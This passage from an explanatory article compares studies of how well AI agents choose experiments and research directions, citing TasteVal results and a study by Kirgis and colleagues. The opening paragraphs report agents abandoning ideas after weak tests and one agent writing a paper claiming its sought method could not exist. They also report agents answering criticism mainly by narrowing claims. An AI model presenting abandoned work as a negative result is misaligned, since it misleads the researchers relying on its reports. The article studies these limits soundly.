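The agents did the engineering well. They searched the literature, fixed problems with the processors and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents had trouble deciding which ideas to keep. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the method it had been looking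 for couldn't exist.

The agents rejected their ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. Failing such a test is only weak evidence against an idea. An experienced researcher might have designed a stronger test before giving up on the most ambitious idea.

The agents could ask other AI models to critique their drafts, and these reviews included many of the problems that the authors later found. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

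Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw many of the same failures. Even so, two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results.

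### Comparing the two studies

The results may differ because Kirgis and colleagues tested older models. Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, and might have done better on the open-ended questions. But this can't explain the whole difference. Opus 4.8 got about the same final scores on TasteVal as the best human experts, yet in their study, with slightly less reasoning, it produced two papers that the authors firmly rejected.

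In the open-ended questions, unlike the TasteVal tasks, the agents had no score to improve, had to decide what would count as an answer, and had to explain their results to a reader. Any of these differences could have caused the failure. Efficiency dropped when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores, which suggests that the lack of a clear measure was part of the problem.

Together, the results fit the expectation that agents will learn to choose experiments before research directions. They are only limited evidence about project-level taste, because Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents their questions. Other evidence on choosing projects is mixed. *TastyBench* reported that models close to the best available in late 2025 were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, although its authors suspect this measure of taste is flawed. Later models did well when comparing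 two papers with very different citation counts.

Neither study shows how the models acquired their judgement. Opus 5.5 may have learned to choose experiments from papers, from rewards on programming tasks, from records of earlier experiments, or by reasoning from general knowledge. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the leading companies may not yet train their models directly for experimental taste, so the improvement could be a by-product of better general abilities. Some developers have started to train models specifically for research. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, reported early signs of research taste in an openly available model that Inherent had trained further as an AI scientist.

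Developers would need to train several copies of one model on different evidence to find out which kind of feedback matters. One copy might get only papers, another might also get experimental results, and a third might get records of discussions and failed projects. If all three chose research directions equally well, the missing conversations would matter less than the count suggests. If the third chose better than the other two, what human researchers learn from one another would be much harder to replace.

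### Three ways to choose better experiments

One argument on AI forums is that an agent can get better at choosing experiments only by making more observations, learning more from each one, or thinking longer before choosing. *You can't skip exploration* makes a similar distinction and adds that even the best reasoner can't discover the details of an unfamiliar subject without experiments.

Agents can gather many more observations than human researchers. An attempt by Opus 5.5 on TasteVal contained about 24 experiments and cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. A hundred attempts would cost roughly $28,000 and contain about 2,400 experiments, which is eight times the number of questions the central researcher answers in ten years. Copies of a model could also share all their results, which people can't do.

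Running more copies of a model doesn't always provide much more information, though. The copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred answers to the same question may be only as informative as a few independent ones. Slow outcomes also don't arrive any sooner, since a thousand copies must wait as long as one to see whether other researchers build on a result.

It is less clear that current agents learn a lot from each observation. Kirgis and colleagues describe a test in which Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had models play a complex board game. The models could write notes on what they had learned but did not improve even after 30 attempts. The argument from human researchers depends on people learning a good deal from about that many project outcomes. A board game isn't research, and taking notes is different from training a model, but the result is a reason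 not to assume that agents will learn as efficiently as people.

Models show some signs of progress in predicting experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results of the same attempt. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that guess's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. A model that can reliably predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use compute to run it.

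Longer thinking also helps, at least on TasteVal. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 rose from 0.58 with little reasoning to 0.97 with a medium amount and 1.29 with the most. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote a numerical prediction before seeing the result, and decided in advance when it would stop an experiment. On six tasks, the extra thinking during experiments raised efficiency by a further 38% and cost by 53%. The interval for the change in efficiency ran from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so this extra thinking may not have helped.

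Thinking longer can't replace evidence an agent lacks. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, more reasoning led to better literature reviews and clearer writing, but the agents still gave up on good ideas too soon and left more than half of their model budget unspent. An agent with weak taste can think for a long time about which small test to run next without considering whether it should work on a different question.
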